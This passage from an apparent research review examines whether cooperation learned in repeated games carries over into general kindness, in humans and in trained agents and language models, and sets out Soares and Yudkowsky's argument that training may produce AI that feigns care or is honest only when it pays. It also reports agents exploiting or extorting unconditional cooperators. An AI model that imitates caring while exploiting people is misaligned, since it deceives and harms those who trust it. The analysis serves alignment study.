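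Trained agents often have explicit information about their situation. A prompt may specify that a game has only one round, and training can teach a network to respond differently when it does. The six language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested always defected in single-round games but often cooperated when the same partners met repeatedly. Information about the partner can have a similar effect. Weis and colleagues' learners stopped cooperating when a signal identified their partner as another learner, and Baker's agents reciprocated less reliably when they had trained knowing whose rewards they shared.

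None of these studies trained agents on a mixture of one-off and continuing encounters while varying how well the agents could tell the two apart. Doing so would directly test Delton and colleagues' argument in reinforcement learning. If the argument is right, agents trained with a poor signal of the encounter type will help in one-off encounters, and agents trained with a good signal won't. Researchers could also give the first group a perfect signal after training. If those agents still helped at first, the habit would have outlasted the uncertainty that produced it. If further training with the perfect signal then removed the habit, it would be a leftover of earlier learning and not a stable goal.

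### Habits that people carry from one game to another

In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) ran a similar experiment with 96 people, who played about fifty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In one group, each round had a 7/8 chance of leading to another with the same partner, and most participants cooperated. In the other, the chance was 1/8 and the temptation to defect was larger, so most defected. Both groups then played several one-off games in which they could give money to others.

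The people from the cooperative environment were more generous in the dictator game, giving away 22.7% of their money compared with 9.5% for the other group. The result held in an online version with 237 people, where the two groups gave away 27.4% and 16.5%. The recipients in that version had not taken part in the earlier games, so the participants couldn't have been repaying earlier partners, and the recipients had no chance to repay them.

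Peysakhovich and Rand attribute this to habit. They argue that people absorb whatever behaviour usually succeeds and apply it elsewhere unless they stop to think. They gave participants three short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. Among the 65 people who got at least one wrong, the earlier games had a clear effect on giving. Among the 31 who got all three right, the effect wasn't statistically significant. People who think more carefully may be like agents with a better signal, since they notice that the old rule no longer works, but 31 people is a small sample for that conclusion.

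The experiment also doesn't show that cooperation made anybody kinder, because every participant played one of the two kinds of repeated game, and the defecting group may have become more selfish. Arechar and colleagues' participants gave about 25% in a dictator game before playing any repeated games, slightly more than Peysakhovich and Rand's cooperative group gave afterwards. The comparison is rough because the two studies recruited different people, but it fits the idea that bad experience caused most of the difference between the groups.

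Arechar and colleagues found much weaker carry-over. Participants played long and short games, in either order, and then a second dictator game. The order made no difference to giving. People who had just finished the short games gave 19.6%, and those who had just finished the long ones gave 19.0%. Both groups gave less than they had at the start. When participants moved from long games to short ones, cooperation fell only from 48% to 40% in the first round, but it soon dropped further as they adjusted.

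Both groups experienced both environments, so this isn't a direct replication. Playing short games may undo the effect of long ones. Cooperation in the long games was also only about 55%, compared with roughly 90% in the earlier study, so participants may not have formed much of a habit.

A related finding did fail a direct replication. Rand and two colleagues reported in 2012 that people contributed more to a group project when they had to decide within ten seconds than when they had to wait. This seemed to support the idea that cooperation is an intuitive habit. *Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017) combined new results from 21 laboratories and 3,596 participants. People under time pressure contributed 0.4 percentage points less than the others, compared with 8.6 points more in the original data.

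About two-thirds of the people under time pressure missed the deadline, so this is a weak test of how actual haste affects cooperation. Excluding them produces a gap of about 10 points, but also removes slow deciders, who tend to cooperate less anyway. Bouwmeester and colleagues conclude that the data are consistent with no effect of time pressure. This weakens the proposed explanation for carry-over, but the study did not test carry-over itself.

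Other experiments suggest that habits pass more easily between similar situations. *Spillover Effects in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Chang, 2024) found a lasting increase in cooperation when people moved from repeated games that favoured it to repeated games where it was harder to sustain. *Fostering cooperation through continuous time experience in finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Cheng and Zhao, 2025) found that people cooperated more in games with separate rounds if they had first played a version that let them change their move at any moment. Both games had a fixed end, and cooperating in the early rounds of such a game can be good strategy, so more cooperation overall doesn't imply more help in the last round.

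When the second situation is less like the first, the results are mixed. In *From good institutions to good norms*, people gave more in a dictator game after playing a group game in which a central authority punished free-riders, but they were no more willing to punish others themselves. In an experiment by Engl and colleagues (2021), as summarized by the American Economic Association, a minimum-contribution rule in one group game increased contributions in another but did not make participants more trusting in later trust games.

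Human habits can outlast the incentives that formed them, at least for the length of a laboratory session. The best evidence that these habits extend to strangers who can't reciprocate comes from Peysakhovich and Rand, but it needs a direct replication with a control group that plays no repeated games. The participants also had a lifetime of social experience, which a network trained from scratch lacks.

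### The dispute over AI kindness

In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares argues that training among other agents won't make an AI kind, though he accepts that motives can outlive the incentives behind them. In his account, kindness first helped human ancestors have more children, and people came to value it for its own sake. He argues that an AI would probably come to value something else. Kindness helped people form alliances, but a reputation for honesty could also do that, as could a mind whose workings others can inspect.

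Soares also thinks that to be kind in a way people would recognise, an agent has to give others' goals the right weight, be patient for long enough and guard against cheats without becoming suspicious of everyone. Human empathy may also depend on people understanding others with the same mental processes they use to understand themselves, and an AI may not be built that way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop the argument on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?* suggests that human kindness may have depended on life in small tribes, where people had limited ability to deceive one another and to track who was related to whom. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they reject recreating those conditions in a simulated tribe. Biologists don't have a complete theory of how kindness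 evolved, so the simulation's designers would probably leave out something essential. They also doubt that evolution would produce the same result twice.

Their most specific argument is that natural selection and reinforcement learning store what they learn differently. Natural selection has to build a whole brain from about 750 megabytes of DNA. That is too little to encode a complete guide to when betrayal is safe, so a simple solution is to build people who really are good friends. Reinforcement learning adjusts every connection in a network directly and can store far more detailed patterns. It could therefore produce an agent that is honest only when honesty increases its reward.

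In Delton and colleagues' first set of simulations, agents were generous even when almost certain that an encounter was one-off, because a single inherited number set their response in all such cases. A large network could learn a separate response for each level of certainty and keep only the generosity that increased its reward. If this is right, whether a strategy becomes a general disposition depends on how finely the learning process can tune behaviour, and training a bigger network for longer should make it more likely to help only when helping increases its reward.

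There are two main replies. One is that training doesn't remove every rule that has stopped being useful. If defenceless partners or known last rounds were rare in training, training would have done little to teach a network to make an exception for them. The network may keep a simple rule of helping those who help, as people seem to. The other reply is that an AI needn't reproduce human kindness in full to care about others. There may be many ways to care if there are many ways to get the benefits of kindness without caring. Designers could reward an agent directly for others' welfare instead of relying on tribal life to produce the motive.

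Most experiments with selfishly trained agents support Soares's view. Eccles and colleagues' innovators cleaned the river less when they continued training without partners who reciprocated. M-FOS used the same objective throughout, but learned tit-for-tat with copies of itself and extortion with naive learners. Language models trained to reciprocate took more than their share from an unconditional cooperator, although failed training runs may partly explain this.

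Baker's agents, trained with random stakes in one another's rewards, are the best example in favor of a general disposition to help. They still held back somewhat from exploiting a constant cooperator once those stakes were gone, so some of their restraint outlasted the incentive that produced it. But they didn't know when the game would end, and they may have continued to act as though the cooperator might share their rewards or retaliate. Testing them in a known last round, with a partner they knew couldn't retaliate, would help separate these explanations from a disposition to help.

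Mao and colleagues' experiment confirms that rewarding agents directly for others' welfare produces agents that help. Some evidence also suggests that such training can extend to new situations. In *Pedagogical Games*, language models trained with moral rewards in games about numbers took fewer harmful actions in unrelated environments. This supports the second reply more than the first, since the researchers put concern for others into the reward rather than waiting for it to emerge from self-interest.

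Rewarding concern for others doesn't settle the details that Soares worries about. In Demir and colleagues' experiment, agents rewarded for equality attacked those who earned more. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' Bayesian Reciprocator values the welfare of others like itself but gradually stops helping altruists. Both kinds of agent give weight to others' rewards, but neither is what most people would call kind. Their designers could see the problem in a small game and correct the formula, as Demir and colleagues did. It would be harder to find in an AI that acts in many more situations than anyone can test.

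Those who think training can produce a general disposition to help can point out that people are good at spotting others who only pretend to care, and that the pretenders do worse as a result. Where partners can detect motives, really caring may be the easiest way to look trustworthy. But in nearly all the experiments on learned reciprocity, partners respond only to what an agent does, so an agent that cares and one that imitates it perfectly earn the same reward, and training can't favour the first on that basis. An experiment in which partners could inspect an agent's network before deciding whether to trust it would be closer to the conditions that are supposed to have made people kind.

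Language models learn from what people have written about friendship and betrayal, but that may not be enough to give them a general disposition to help. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that predicting kind people doesn't require being kind, just as predicting what drunk people will say doesn't require being drunk. Tewolde and colleagues observed models defecting in single-round games, which shows that knowing about kindness isn't enough to produce it there. These defections are weak evidence about a model's motives elsewhere, since a model may treat an abstract game with points as something to win, as many people do.

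Soares's remaining argument is that, after training, an AI that examines its own motives might notice that it is kind only to people it can see, and resolve the inconsistency by dropping kindness altogether instead of extending it to everyone. The small networks in Coins, Clean Up, and the orchard used by Mao and colleagues cannot examine or revise their goals, so even if one passed every test for a general disposition to help, the result would not weaken this argument.
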